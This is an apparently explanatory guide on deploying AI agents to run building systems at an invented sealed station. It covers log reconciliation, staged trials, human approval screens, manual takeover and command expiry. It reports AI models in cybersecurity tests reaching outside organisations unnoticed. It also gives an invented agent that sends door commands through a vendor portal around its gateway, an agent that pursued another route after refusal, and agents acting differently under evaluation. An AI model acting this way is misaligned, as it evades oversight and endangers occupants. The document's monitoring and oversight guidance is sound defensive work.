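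Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, checked its own hacking tests after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes unauthorised access to three organisations, with the earliest incidents in April. The company began its review on 23 July, found all three cases by the next day, and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach hadn't noticed the access.

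Anthropic already had the records it needed, and once it searched the transcripts of 141,006 test runs, it found the incidents in two days. Both Anthropic and its testing partner had believed that the models couldn't reach the internet. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the logs in real time and checking the internet connections before the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner. By September, the company had disclosed a fourth incident beyond those in the July review, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, according to Hindustan Times.

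| Incident | Access began | AI company found it | Delay | Did the affected organisation notice first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Up to 54 days | No |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 19–20 July | 8–9 days | Yes |
| Anthropic's tests | April | 24 July | About three months | No, for the two it reached |

These figures don't show how long such actions usually go unnoticed, because they cover only the cases that somebody eventually found. A facility's occupants might notice sooner, since they may feel a change in temperature or hear a fan stop. But they wouldn't feel a changed alarm threshold, and the air in a closed cabin can exceed the exposure limit within hours, so the station can't rely on somebody reading the record three months later.

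### Comparing the gateway's record with the controllers' logs

OpenAI confirmed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion by comparing records with that company. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI found login credentials in files its agents had stored elsewhere. When it asked to have them revoked, it learned that they already had been; Hugging Face had replaced two of them during its own investigation. Hugging Face's evidence also included the name of an OpenAI server.

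A facility owner can make this kind of comparison routinely, without waiting for an incident. The controllers keep their own logs of changes, whether a command comes from the gateway, an operator's screen or a vendor's portal. The owner copies these logs to a machine that the agent can't reach, makes sure all the clocks agree, and matches each change to the gateway's record by control point, value and time. Changes missing from that record may appear in the operators' log or a fixed schedule.

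One month at the station might produce the following result.

| Source of the change | Changes in the controllers' logs |
|---|---|
| Gateway's record | 9,860 |
| Operators' log | 1,900 |
| Fixed schedules and fire-panel tests | 530 |
| No match | 110 |
| Total | 12,400 |

The 110 unmatched changes are only 0.9 percent of the total. If the owner investigated only when the difference exceeded 1 percent, they would miss the agent's door commands, so somebody has to explain every unmatched change. Ten of them are adjustments a technician made with a laptop plugged into a controller. The other 100 are all at doors, and the firewall shows that the agent's machine was connected to the vendor's portal each time. The owner can now cancel the portal login and make the agent send its door requests through the gateway.

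The comparison also finds commands that the gateway sent but the controllers didn't log. There were 40 of these among the 9,900 commands sent. Interlocks refused 31, and nine were lost during a network fault. If the gateway had recorded those nine as carried out, its record of the building's state would have been wrong.

Some actions can escape both records. An old controller may keep no log. A separate recorder can read its values every ten seconds, but it could miss a door that unlocks for three seconds. If the agent has obtained an operator's login, its commands will match the operators' log and look like that operator's. The crew should check that log for changes nobody remembers making, especially ones made while the named operator was asleep. Reading data changes nothing in a controller, so to find unrecorded camera use, the owner has to compare the agent's record with the camera software's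 access log.

If the owner compares the records once a month, an unauthorised command can go unnoticed for a month. Software can do the matching every night and list only the unexplained changes for a person to review. To test the matching, a technician can occasionally change a harmless value, such as the brightness of a storeroom light, directly at the controller without telling the reviewer. If the change isn't on the next morning's list, the software is not catching every unexplained change.

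## Widening the agent's access in stages

Permissions, a gateway and a complete record limit the harm an agent can do, but an owner can't learn from them whether it will run the equipment well. That takes a trial, and a trial on live equipment can do harm. ASD's ACSC and its partners therefore recommend progressive deployment, in which the agent gets more access and independence in phases and loses some after failures.

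### Whether the job needs an agent

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to consider whether an established capability would meet their needs before turning to AI. ASD's ACSC and its partners add the simpler option of dropping a low-value task.

Many jobs at the invented station need no agent. A motion sensor and a timer can switch off the lights in an empty corridor. Model predictive control suits harder problems, such as deciding when to start heating before a cold morning. It uses a mathematical model of the building to calculate the best settings for the next few hours. Another option is reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which settings work.

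In *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning. They consider conventional methods more direct and easier to verify for well-defined control tasks, and see more promise for language models in work that involves text, such as cleaning up inconsistent point names or answering operators' questions from manuals.

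An agent is therefore worth considering when the task depends on information that ordinary controllers can't use. For example, if a work order schedules painters in one wing for three days, that wing needs more ventilation, but a timer can't get that information from the work order.

The owner should compare the agent with the best ordinary alternative rather than with the building as it is now. Suppose an agent would cut the station's electricity use by 11 percent, but a properly set timer would cut it by 8 percent. (All the station's figures in this section are invented.) The agent adds only 3 percentage points of savings, which the owner has to weigh against the cost of the gateway, the tests and the monitoring.

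### Seven stages

If the agent still looks worthwhile, the station's owner might use these stages and thresholds.

| Stage | Move on when | Go back when |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Simulation | The agent handles 300 simulated faults without a dangerous command | It gives a dangerous command: change the design and restart the count |
| 2. Hardware test rig | The equipment ends in a safe state in all 30 tests, including lost connections | The rig and the simulation disagree: correct the simulation and repeat stage 1 |
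| 3. Reading live data | The agent correctly answers 100 questions that technicians can check on the spot | It presents an estimate as a measurement: return to stage 1 |
| 4. Shadow operation | A full heating season passes without a dangerous command | It gives a dangerous command: return to stage 1 |
| 5. Advice to operators | Operators carry out 200 recommendations, with the predicted results | Results repeatedly differ from predictions: return to stage 4 |
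| 6. Commands in one subsystem | 3,000 hours pass without a dangerous command | It gives a dangerous command: return to stage 4 |
| 7. Commands in several subsystems | There is no further stage, but the owner reviews the agent's access every three months | Two subsystems conflict: return to stage 6 |

A dangerous command here means one that breaks a safety requirement from the hazard analysis, even if the gateway blocks it. Counting blocked commands gives the owner much more evidence than waiting for an accident.

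The owner should write down the thresholds before the trial, because it is tempting to excuse a failure afterwards. CISA and ASD's ACSC also want owners to set thresholds for returning a process to non-AI control. That switch should be immediate and automatic. The owner can then investigate and decide which stage the agent returns to.

### Simulation

In a simulation, an owner can test the agent on faults that are too dangerous to cause in the building or too rare to wait for. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents this way in *From Detection to Action*, using a simulated mixing plant with four tanks and a simulated chemical reactor with a cooling jacket. Monitoring software identified the fault, and the agents proposed a way to recover. A program then tested each proposal in simulation before it could take effect. If the proposal failed, the agents could revise it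 a limited number of times before a safety fallback took over.

The researchers ran each fault ten times with each of two small OpenAI models.

| Simulated fault | Successes with GPT-4.1-mini | Successes with GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing plant: pump failure | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing plant: weakened pump | 10 | 5 |
| Mixing plant: clogging | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing plant: faulty sensor | 10 | 6 |
| Mixing plant: leak | 10 | 10 |
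| Reactor: fouling that reduces cooling | 8 | 9 |
| Reactor: weakened pump | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor: cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 | 4 |
| Total out of 80 | 78 | 64 |

(The paper gives totals of 60 out of 60 and 51 out of 60 for the mixing plant, which seem to include ten runs without a fault.)

GPT-4o-mini always switched on the devices that the recovery needed. With the weakened pump, it erred by also switching on the main pump, which the recovery plan had left out. With the stuck cooling valve, it kept proposing settings that failed the check until it ran out of attempts. The researchers counted those runs as failures even though the fallback could keep the plant running.

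The check worked only because the researchers had programmed the faults into the simulation. As Vyas and colleagues acknowledge, a simulation can't validate a response to a fault that nobody has modelled. For example, a simulation in which dampers are always open or shut can't test the response to a damper that sticks halfway.

Simulations can also show how an agent copes over a long period. In *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI*, Kaushik, Tan and Yu (2026) had agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna manage a simulated wheat field for 241 days, deciding when to water and fertilise it. They compared the agents with a reinforcement-learning controller they had trained for the task. Under the controller's training conditions, the agents grew 4,152 kilograms per hectare and the controller grew 5,976. When the researchers changed the weather, location and soil, the agents grew 6,519 kilograms per hectare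 and the controller grew 110.

The result suggests that a language-model agent may adapt better to an unfamiliar building than a controller trained elsewhere. But the researchers had trained the controller on one year's weather in one place, so its poor performance elsewhere is not very surprising. A controller trained on many years of weather and many soils would have been harder to beat. The researchers also tested only one changed environment, and an agent managing a wheat field has days to correct a mistake.

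Most research on language models for building control has not gone beyond this stage. Of the 15 control studies that Neubauer and colleagues reviewed, 12 used only simulation. One study of hospital chillers was described as a field study, but the reviewers found that its system had been evaluated in a simulation calibrated to the plant.

### A hardware test rig

On a test rig, the agent works with real controllers, sensors and motors that serve no occupied room. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend this stage after simpler tests and before any test in production. A rig can reveal slow replies, lost messages and devices that don't behave as their manuals describe. For example, a simulation that used the correct valve labels would not have revealed that the labels on the coating machine were swapped.

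In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) compared a rig with a simulation of it. The rig had two small heaters, one with a fan blowing on it, and the agent had to keep their average temperature at a set point. The researchers compared GPT-3.5 with a PID controller, which uses the standard feedback formula of industrial control.

The conventional controller did better than GPT-3.5 in both settings, although the abstract describes their performance as similar. GPT-3.5's average error was about 35 percent larger than the conventional controller's on the rig and nearly three times as large in the simulation. GPT-3.5 took an average of 12 seconds to reply in the simulation and 34 seconds on the rig, where its slowest reply took 73 seconds.

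The delay was partly self-reinforcing because the heaters kept running on the last command while the model worked out the next one. The temperatures then no longer matched the model's predictions, so it needed more attempts. In the simulation, the researchers had stopped the clock for 30 seconds to let the model reply, but a real building keeps changing during that time.

The models also made physics mistakes. In one case, the model gave both heaters equal power although one was already hotter, and the hotter one overheated. Another calculation ignored heat loss. In a 30-second comparison, the model's predicted temperature ended up 3.3 degrees too high.

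GPT-3.5 is an old model, and current ones would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But the conventional controller is cheap and fast, so even a perfect score would be a weak reason to replace it with an agent. The rig also had no occupants and only one temperature target, so it could not show how an agent would handle a building whose occupants want different things.

### Live data and shadow operation

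When the agent starts reading live data, the owner learns whether it understands this building. A technician can ask it which rooms a fan serves or whether a door is open, then check the answer in person. This stage also shows whether the agent reports missing readings honestly and whether text in work orders distorts its reports, but not whether it would choose good commands.

Shadow operation tests those choices. The agent works as if it were in charge, but the gateway checks and records its commands without passing them on. An engineer then reviews the commands the gateway would have refused and those that differ from what the building's systems actually did. The engineer should also look for times when the agent should have acted but didn't.

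The weakness of shadow operation is that the building doesn't respond to the agent's commands. Suppose the agent orders a cabin's temperature down from 21 to 19 °C at 22:00. At 22:30 the cabin is still at 21 °C, so the agent may order 18 °C or conclude that the heating is broken. The engineer can judge the first command fairly, but not the ones that follow, because the agent chose them after seeing the first have no effect. For the same reason, shadow operation can't reveal whether an agent would overcorrect, making a room too cold, then too hot, then too cold again.

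One remedy is to feed the recorded commands into a simulation and compare its predictions with how the real building behaved. Another is to restart the agent regularly, so that more of its commands are first responses to a real situation.

ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. The agent should therefore not be told that its commands have no effect, although it may work this out from the readings.

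A shadow trial in June also shows little about how an agent will handle heating in January. For systems that learn occupants' comfort preferences, Neubauer and colleagues would want a test lasting at least one full heating or cooling season in a real building before they considered a system close to use, and none of the studies they reviewed had done this. An owner can test the agent on rare events sooner by replaying recorded data from past incidents, such as a fan failure.

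### Advice to operators

At the advice stage, the agent recommends a command and a person decides whether to carry it out. Because some of the agent's commands are now carried out, the owner can compare their predicted results with the real ones.

Google's data centres went through this stage in 2016, as Evans and Gao (2016) announced in *DeepMind AI reduces energy used for cooling Google data centers by 40%*. DeepMind, Google's AI company, trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors to predict a data centre's energy efficiency. Other networks predicted its temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would keep the data centre within its operating limits.

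DeepMind reported that the system consistently cut the energy used for cooling by 40 percent in tests at a live data centre. It also reported a 15 percent reduction in total overhead, meaning energy that did not go to the computers. These are the company's own figures, which it illustrated in the announcement with a single typical day on which staff switched the recommendations on and off.

The main uncertainty at this stage is how the agent would perform without operators filtering its recommendations. If operators reject the worst 5 percent, the energy savings and safety record reflect the operators' decisions as well as the agent's. The owner should therefore have operators record why they rejected each recommendation, and count any rejected recommendation that was dangerous against the agent. Busy operators may also approve recommendations without checking them.

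Neubauer and colleagues think the most credible next step for language models is to recommend settings, with a physics-based model approving each one. The strongest evidence they found from a real building comes from an office where a language model chose temperature settings using occupants' feedback, sensor data and heat maps. The researchers who ran that trial reported energy savings of 47.9 percent over two periods totalling about seven and a half weeks. People remained involved in the control, and such a short trial in one office is weak evidence about other buildings or the rest of the year.

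### Limited commands in one subsystem

Google's operators found that carrying out the system's recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether the system could carry them out itself. In August 2018 Google announced that it could. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains that every five minutes the system read the sensors, predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and chose the one that should use the least energy within the safety limits. The data centre's local controls then checked the chosen actions before carrying them out.

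The engineers built in eight safeguards:

- The AI estimated its confidence in each possible action and discarded those with low confidence.
- Both the AI and the local controls checked actions against safety limits.
- Software continuously monitored whether the AI was breaking those limits.
- If it did, the plant automatically switched to a neutral state.
- The switch was gradual, to avoid sudden changes in the equipment.
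- The AI in the cloud stayed in constant communication with the plant.
- Conventional control rules were ready to take over.
- Operators could override the AI at any time.

Google's data center cooling algorithm issued individual commands by itself, but operators still supervised the system and set its limits. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) described the algorithm as managing the cooling "all by itself", which is true only of those commands.

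Gamble and Gao report that the improvement over the plants' past efficiency grew from 12 percent at launch to around 30 percent nine months later, as the system collected more data. They had confined the system to a narrow operating range, which reduced its energy savings, and planned to widen the range later. The 30 percent isn't directly comparable with the 40 percent from 2016, because the company used a different measure and averaged the later figure over several data centres.

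DeepMind and Google later tested a reinforcement-learning system at two commercial facilities with Trane Technologies, which supplies building management systems. The system saved about 9 percent at one and 13 percent at the other. These savings are useful but much smaller than the 30 percent Google achieved at its own sites, so an owner should not budget for that much.

This history is good evidence that an owner can move safely from advice to direct control, but weaker evidence about language-model agents. Google's system took in numbers from one kind of plant and produced settings for it. It read no emails or work orders, so nobody could use them to pass it hidden instructions. Its mistakes would also have overheated computers rather than deprived people of air.

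No language-model system has a comparable published record in buildings. Neubauer and colleagues reviewed 66 studies, and none reported sustained operation. They classed three as close to use and the other 63, including 13 of the 15 control studies, as research only. Their review covers peer-reviewed papers up to March 2026, so it may miss recent commercial work.

### Joining subsystems

An agent that has safely run the heating and the ventilation separately can still fail when it runs both. Suppose the station's heaters and fans share a circuit that can carry 12 kilowatts. The agent's use of the circuit peaked at 8 kilowatts in the heating trial and 5 in the ventilation trial. On a cold, damp night, the agent warms the cabins and increases the airflow to dry them. The heaters and fans together draw 13 kilowatts, and the circuit breaker trips.

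Neither trial could have revealed this, because ordinary controls ran the other subsystem in each. The agent may also behave differently once it has more options. For example, an agent that controls only the heating has to cool a warm room by turning the heater down, whereas one that also controls the ventilation may leave the heater on and bring in cold air.

The owner therefore has to return to simulation to test the combination against the conflicts that the hazard analysis identified, and then repeat shadow operation. Adding one subsystem at a time is easiest. Four subsystems have six pairs and six subsystems have 15, so each addition requires more tests than the last. Hours of safe operation in separate subsystems don't count towards the total for the combination.

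### How long a trial has to last

Owners often want to know how many trouble-free hours are enough. Suppose dangerous events happen at random, at a steady rate of *r* per hour. The chance of seeing none in *n* hours is:

e^(−r × n)

To find the highest rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5 percent. At any higher rate, a trial without a dangerous event would happen less than one time in 20. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so:

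r = 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives a 95 percent upper bound on the rate.

| Highest rate the owner wants to accept | Hours needed without a dangerous event | Time at one site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 per hour | 3,000 | about 4 months |
| 1 in 10,000 per hour | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 100,000 per hour | 300,000 | 34 years |

A rate of 1 in 10,000 per hour would still mean a dangerous event nearly once a year. The lowest failure rate that IEC allows anyone to assume for an ordinary control system is 1 in 100,000 per hour, and the owner would need a 34-year trial to support it. If one dangerous event happens during a trial, the bound rises to about 4.7 ÷ n, and the 3.4-year trial would have to last 5.4 years.

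The same rule applies to test runs. In the mixing plant, GPT-4.1-mini handled all 50 simulated faults, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6 percent. If the agent handles all 300 simulated faults in the station's first stage, the bound would fall to 1 percent, but only for faults like those in the simulation.

A vendor could collect operating hours faster by running the same agent in many buildings. A hundred sites would reach 300,000 hours in about four months. But the total is meaningful only if the sites are similar, run the same version and report every dangerous event. The owner of a sealed station would also learn little from four months at a hundred offices about how the agent would manage the air supply, because the station's occupants can't open a window if it fails.

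No matter how long a trial lasts, it doesn't show how the agent would respond to emergencies that never occur during it, such as a fire or a failed removal unit.

Trials alone therefore can't justify giving an agent control of life support. They can support a more modest claim if an independent safety function can stop the agent's dangerous commands. Suppose a trial of 3,000 hours shows that the agent gives a dangerous command less than once in 1,000 hours, and the safety function fails to stop such a command less than one time in 100. Together they would allow harm less than once in 100,000 hours, provided that the safety function really is independent. Without the safety function, the agent could cause nearly nine dangerous events a year.

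### Returning to an earlier stage after a change

Evidence from a trial applies to the agent and building tested. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend re-evaluating agents when their tools, models or access to resources change. They don't say which stage to return to, but the following would be reasonable for the station.

| Change | Return to | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Simulation, then the test rig and shadow operation | New mistakes in the old tests |
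| New tool, such as access to a calendar | Simulation, after a new hazard analysis | New routes for outside text |
| New or replacement sensor | Reading live data | Different units, position or delay |
| Renovation, or a larger crew | Shadow operation | Limits that no longer suit the rooms |

A new model version needs the most testing because it can change every decision the agent makes. A newer model can also be worse at a given task. In the simulated version of Vyas and Mercangöz's heaters, GPT-4o's average error was about a third larger than that of the older GPT-3.5, and GPT-4o-mini's was about twice as large. Switching to a similar model can be just as risky. In the simulated reactor, replacing GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-4o-mini would have made no difference with the weakened pump, but would have reduced the success rate with the stuck cooling valve from ten out of ten to four out of ten.

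Replacing a sensor can also create a hazard. If a technician replaces one that reports every ten seconds with one that reports every five minutes, the agent may respond to smoke or heat minutes later than before, even though its instructions haven't changed.

Returning to an earlier stage doesn't have to interrupt the service. The old version can keep running the heating while the new one works in shadow operation, which also lets the owner compare the two directly. Repeating the tests is quicker because the owner has already prepared them. At about 50 seconds each, as in the simulated reactor, 300 simulated faults take just over four hours. The contract with the vendor should guarantee that the old version remains available and that the model doesn't change without notice. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend being able to restore a known working version, which is impossible if the vendor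 has withdrawn it.

Frequent updates limit how much evidence an owner can collect about any one version of the model. If the vendor replaces the model every six months, no version runs for more than about 4,400 hours. Even if no dangerous events occurred in that time, the owner could not rule out a rate of six a year.

### The cost of going slowly

Years of trials waste money and energy, but the amount varies enormously between facilities. The station draws 30 kilowatts, so the agent's 3 percent advantage over a timer is worth about 7,900 kilowatt-hours a year, or $1,600 at an assumed 20 cents each, and a year's delay would hardly matter. For a data centre whose cooling draws 10 megawatts, a 30 percent saving at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour would be worth about $2.1 million a year, so its owner has good reason to hurry.

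That owner can often accept the risk of hurrying, too, because the likely harm is damaged equipment and lost business rather than injured people. Owners should match the stages to the risk. An agent that only dims office lights could reasonably skip the test rig and spend two weeks in shadow operation. Some of the savings also come before the last stage. Google reported its 40 percent reduction while people were still carrying out the recommendations.

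A more troubling objection is that stages may create false confidence. After several months without an incident, people tend to assume that the agent is safe, even though nothing may have happened in that time to test it. Passing a stage also feels like an achievement, and a project team with a deadline will want the agent to pass.

Retaking a test makes an agent more likely to pass by luck. Suppose an agent fails 10 percent of the time and must complete ten runs without a failure to pass. It has a 35 percent chance of passing on the first attempt. If the team adjusts the instructions after each failed test but the changes have no effect, the chance of passing within three attempts is 72 percent. The team can reduce this risk by including the runs from earlier attempts in its count, unless it has evidence that a change fixed the problem. It should also test the agent on faults that nobody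 used while adjusting it.

Reporting each result with its limits is a better remedy for the overconfidence than skipping the stages, which would leave the owner with even less evidence and might leave them just as optimistic. "No dangerous commands in 3,000 hours, all between April and August, with no fires or power cuts" gives a manager a much clearer idea of the risk than "passed stage 6". It may also persuade the owner to leave the agent at the advice stage, which is fine if the operators can handle the recommendations.

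## Human approval, manual takeover and disconnection

At the advice stage, a person decides on every command. An agent that has moved past that stage still has to ask about some of them, which at the invented station means the commands for doors and power. Approval protects the station only if the crew have time to consider each request and enough information to recognise a bad one. They also have to be able to run the building after disconnecting the agent. (All the station's figures in this section are invented.)

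### Which commands need a person

Designers or operators choose which commands need approval, mainly by their impact and how easily somebody could undo them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an order of checks that would suit a command gateway. The gateway first blocks anything on a forbidden list, then allows anything on a low-risk list, and holds the rest, including any command nobody has classified, for a person to decide.

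In a building, the owner also has to check that there is time to ask. Approval works only if:

time to harm > time to reach a person + time to decide + time for the equipment to act

Suppose a pipe leaks in the station's workshop, and the water will reach an electrical cabinet in 30 minutes. The agent needs to close the water valve before then. At night the crew may take 10 minutes to respond and one minute to decide, and the valve takes two minutes to close. The total is 13 minutes, so the agent has time to ask for approval. If the water would reach the cabinet in five minutes, the owner should install a water detector that closes the valve by fixed logic.

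| Command | Impact | Can the crew undo it? | Time available | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dim the storeroom lights | Low | Yes, at once | Hours | The agent, within limits |
| Switch off a sample freezer | High | Not once the samples thaw | Hours | A crew member |
| Unlock the laboratory | High | Not if somebody has taken something | Minutes | A crew member |
| Close the dampers around a fire | High | Yes, but perhaps too late | Seconds | The fire panel |
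| Delete camera footage | High | No | Days | Nobody: the agent may not ask |

The owner also decides in advance what happens if nobody answers. Usually the request should expire and the equipment should stay as it is. For the slow leak, though, the gateway could close the valve after 15 minutes without an answer, because a workshop without water is a minor problem. An approval should also expire if the gateway can't carry out the command within a couple of minutes. The gateway should then request approval again, since the situation may have changed.

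### The workload

The station's agent sends 10,000 commands a month. If all of them needed approval, the crew would receive about 333 requests a day, or 30 an hour over an 11-hour day. At 40 seconds each:

30 requests × 40 seconds = 20 minutes of every hour

This adds up to 3.7 hours a day. If only the 400 monthly door and power commands need approval, the crew spend nine minutes a day on about 13 requests.

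Forty seconds is a realistic time for an approval decision if the reviewer has some history to read. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the median decision took 39 seconds when the screen included a full log of the agent's earlier actions. With only a short description, the median was 16 seconds, but people approved more than half of the unsafe requests.

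Approval requests also compete with alarms for the crew's attention. EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, recommends an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes and a peak of no more than ten in ten minutes, according to the Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011). The equipment maker Emerson says industry guidance sets the long-term maximum an operator can manage at 12 an hour. These limits come largely from practical experience, and an approval request probably takes more thought than many alarms. Thirty requests an hour would exceed both the recommended average and the long-term maximum even if no alarm sounded.

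Plants often exceed recommended alarm limits. The Energy Institute lists an average of 1,200 alarms a day in oil and gas, against a recommended 144. Before the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales, two operators received 275 alarms in under 11 minutes, according to the accident report quoted in Yokogawa's *Too Much Information*. Even if they split the alarms evenly, each operator had less than five seconds per alarm.

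Requests can also arrive in bursts. If a power fault led the agent to ask about 25 circuits separately, the last request would wait nearly 17 minutes. The agent could instead submit one plan covering all 25, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) calls plan-level approval. A crew member reading the whole list might also notice that one of the circuits supplies a freezer.

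### How many bad requests people catch

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97 percent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, which suggests that they read plans more carefully, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with. A perfect reviewer would approve 97 percent of requests if 97 percent were harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness.

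Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. During a coding session, each tester saw one clearly dangerous command in place of the real request. Only 13.6 percent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for using this check by default, and the testers had no project of their own to lose, so a station's crew might do better, but they would have to do much better for approval to be a strong safeguard.

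Fatigue only partly explains why human approval fails. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. People who had to decide on all 18 actions still approved 40 percent of those that went too far.

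Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They received only about 11 requests each but approved 67 percent of the excess actions they were asked about. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. The comparison is imperfect because Yan recruited some of this group later and their own rules determined which requests they saw. But it suggests that reducing the number of requests may not be enough to make reviewers careful. "Never" is safer than "ask" for any command the agent doesn't need.

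Experts also defer to bad advice, a tendency called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 percent.

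Requiring two people to approve may not prevent automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) concludes that this bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training or instructions can't prevent it.

### What the approval screen must show

Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user had told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copied the raw invoices into a file, then asked to send the file to the auditor. The recipient was approved and the file name looked ordinary, so the request seemed harmless to anyone who didn't know what was in the file.

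| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising that information may have helped further, but the results are also consistent with no difference between the last two screens. Real reviewers may be less alert than these volunteers because they would see unsafe requests much less often.

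Suppose the station's agent asks to switch off circuit 14 from noon until 18:00 to save electricity. Following the same approach, the screen might show this:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| The owner's rule, word for word | "Stored samples must stay below −60 °C." |
| The exact command | Circuit 14 off, 12:00 to 18:00 |
| The consequence | This circuit supplies freezer 2, which has held all the samples since this morning. They would reach −60 °C at about 15:00. |
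| Whether the crew can undo it | The freezer can restart at once, but warmed samples may be ruined |
| What is unknown | The freezer's temperature sensor last reported at 11:20 |
| If nobody answers | The request expires at 12:10 and the circuit stays on |

The approval request "Switch off circuit 14?" would be much quicker to read than one that explained the effects, but a crew member could hardly judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that problems with human review had contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. In 80, users had turned off the requests, often because there were so many.

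The gateway should build the screen from its own records and measurements rather than the agent's description. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar rule for Anthropic's automated check, which doesn't see the agent's own messages, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. A crew member should be able to open the evidence behind each statement, because a confident but wrong statement about the freezer might be worse than none. Hossain and colleagues have not yet tested how people respond to wrong summaries.

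When someone refuses an agent's command, the refusal should also block other commands that would have the same effect. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several requests, but the agent carried on with another approach. If the crew refuse to let the agent switch off the freezer, the gateway should also block it from raising the freezer's set point.

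The owner can measure how well the crew review requests by occasionally inserting a test request that they should refuse. The gateway must block these test requests even if somebody approves them. If the crew approve five of 20, the owner should assume that they would also approve about a quarter of the real requests they should refuse.

### Keeping people able to take over

When an agent handles the routine work, its operators must handle the hardest situations with little practice. They may have to take over after something has gone wrong, without having followed the decisions that led to it. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

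Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) studied such takeovers in simulated air traffic control in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*. When the automation failed to resolve a conflict between aircraft, participants had to resolve it themselves, and those who had been using less automation were faster. The experiment concerns attention during a task, not how skills fade over years, but inattention and faded skills would both probably slow a takeover at the station.

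Drills can reduce some of operators' overreliance on automation. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people supervise a simulated life support system with an automatic aid that reported and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced the aid missing faults, while others were only told that it might. Those who had experienced misses later overlooked fewer faults, but they were just as likely as the others to follow a wrong diagnosis.

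The station's drills should therefore include faults the agent doesn't report and faults it explains wrongly, though it's unclear how much practice helps with the second kind. For faults too dangerous to cause in the building, the crew could use a simulator. *Design of an Adaptive Human-Machine System* describes one, developed for the European Space Agency, in which an operator manages the oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide and temperature of a spacecraft cabin and takes manual control when the automation fails.

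If the station has six trained operators and holds a drill every month, each can lead two a year. In a typical drill, a colleague disconnects the agent without warning, and the operator runs the ventilation and heating from the local panels for four hours. The owner records how long the operator takes to determine each subsystem's state and restore the right airflow. If that takes 50 minutes but must be done within 30 to prevent harm, the owner needs better panels, more practice or an automatic response.

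The operator also needs a handover page, which the gateway should produce because the agent may have failed. The page lists the agent's commands that are still in force, when each expires, which jobs are half finished and which readings are unknown.

### Commands that outlive the connection

At 18:00 the agent lowers the empty workshop's heating to 8 °C and plans to raise it again at 05:00. At 20:00 the crew disconnect the agent. The heating controller keeps the agent's last command in its BACnet priority slot, so the workshop is still at 8 °C when people arrive for work.

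Commands therefore need expiry times. Suppose the agent has to renew each command every four minutes, and a command expires 15 minutes after its last renewal. The agent can then miss two renewals in a row without disturbing the equipment, and no command stays in force for more than 15 minutes after the connection is lost. If the workshop cools by 2 °C an hour without heating, it loses half a degree in that time. If a room could become dangerous in less than 15 minutes, the expiry time has to be shorter.

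The timer should run in the local controller, because the gateway itself may have failed. If an old controller has no timer, a separate device can clear the agent's commands when the gateway stops communicating. Clearing the commands is not enough for some equipment, such as a motorised valve, which stays where the last command left it unless a spring or a controller moves it back.

Expiry also has to lead somewhere safe, which differs between subsystems.

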